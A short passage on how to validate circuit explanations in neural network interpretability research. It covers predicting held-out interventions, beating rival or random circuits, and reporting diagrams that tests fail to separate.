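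The claim should also predict the results of interventions that the analyst didn't use to find it. An analyst who found a circuit by noising single components could write down what should happen when they remove pairs of components or denoise, then run those tests on new names or cities. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how a model will behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. Méloux and colleagues cite a framework that requires several complementary checks on an explanation.

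Finally, the diagram should do better than a rival, such as a different grouping of the same nodes, a random circuit of the same size, or the best result the method can achieve on an untrained network. The most useful tests are those for which the diagrams predict different results, such as altering A and measuring B to tell a chain from two joint inputs. A larger diagram should also predict enough extra results to justify its additional connections. If two diagrams do equally well on every test, the analyst should publish both and list the interventions that failed to separate them.
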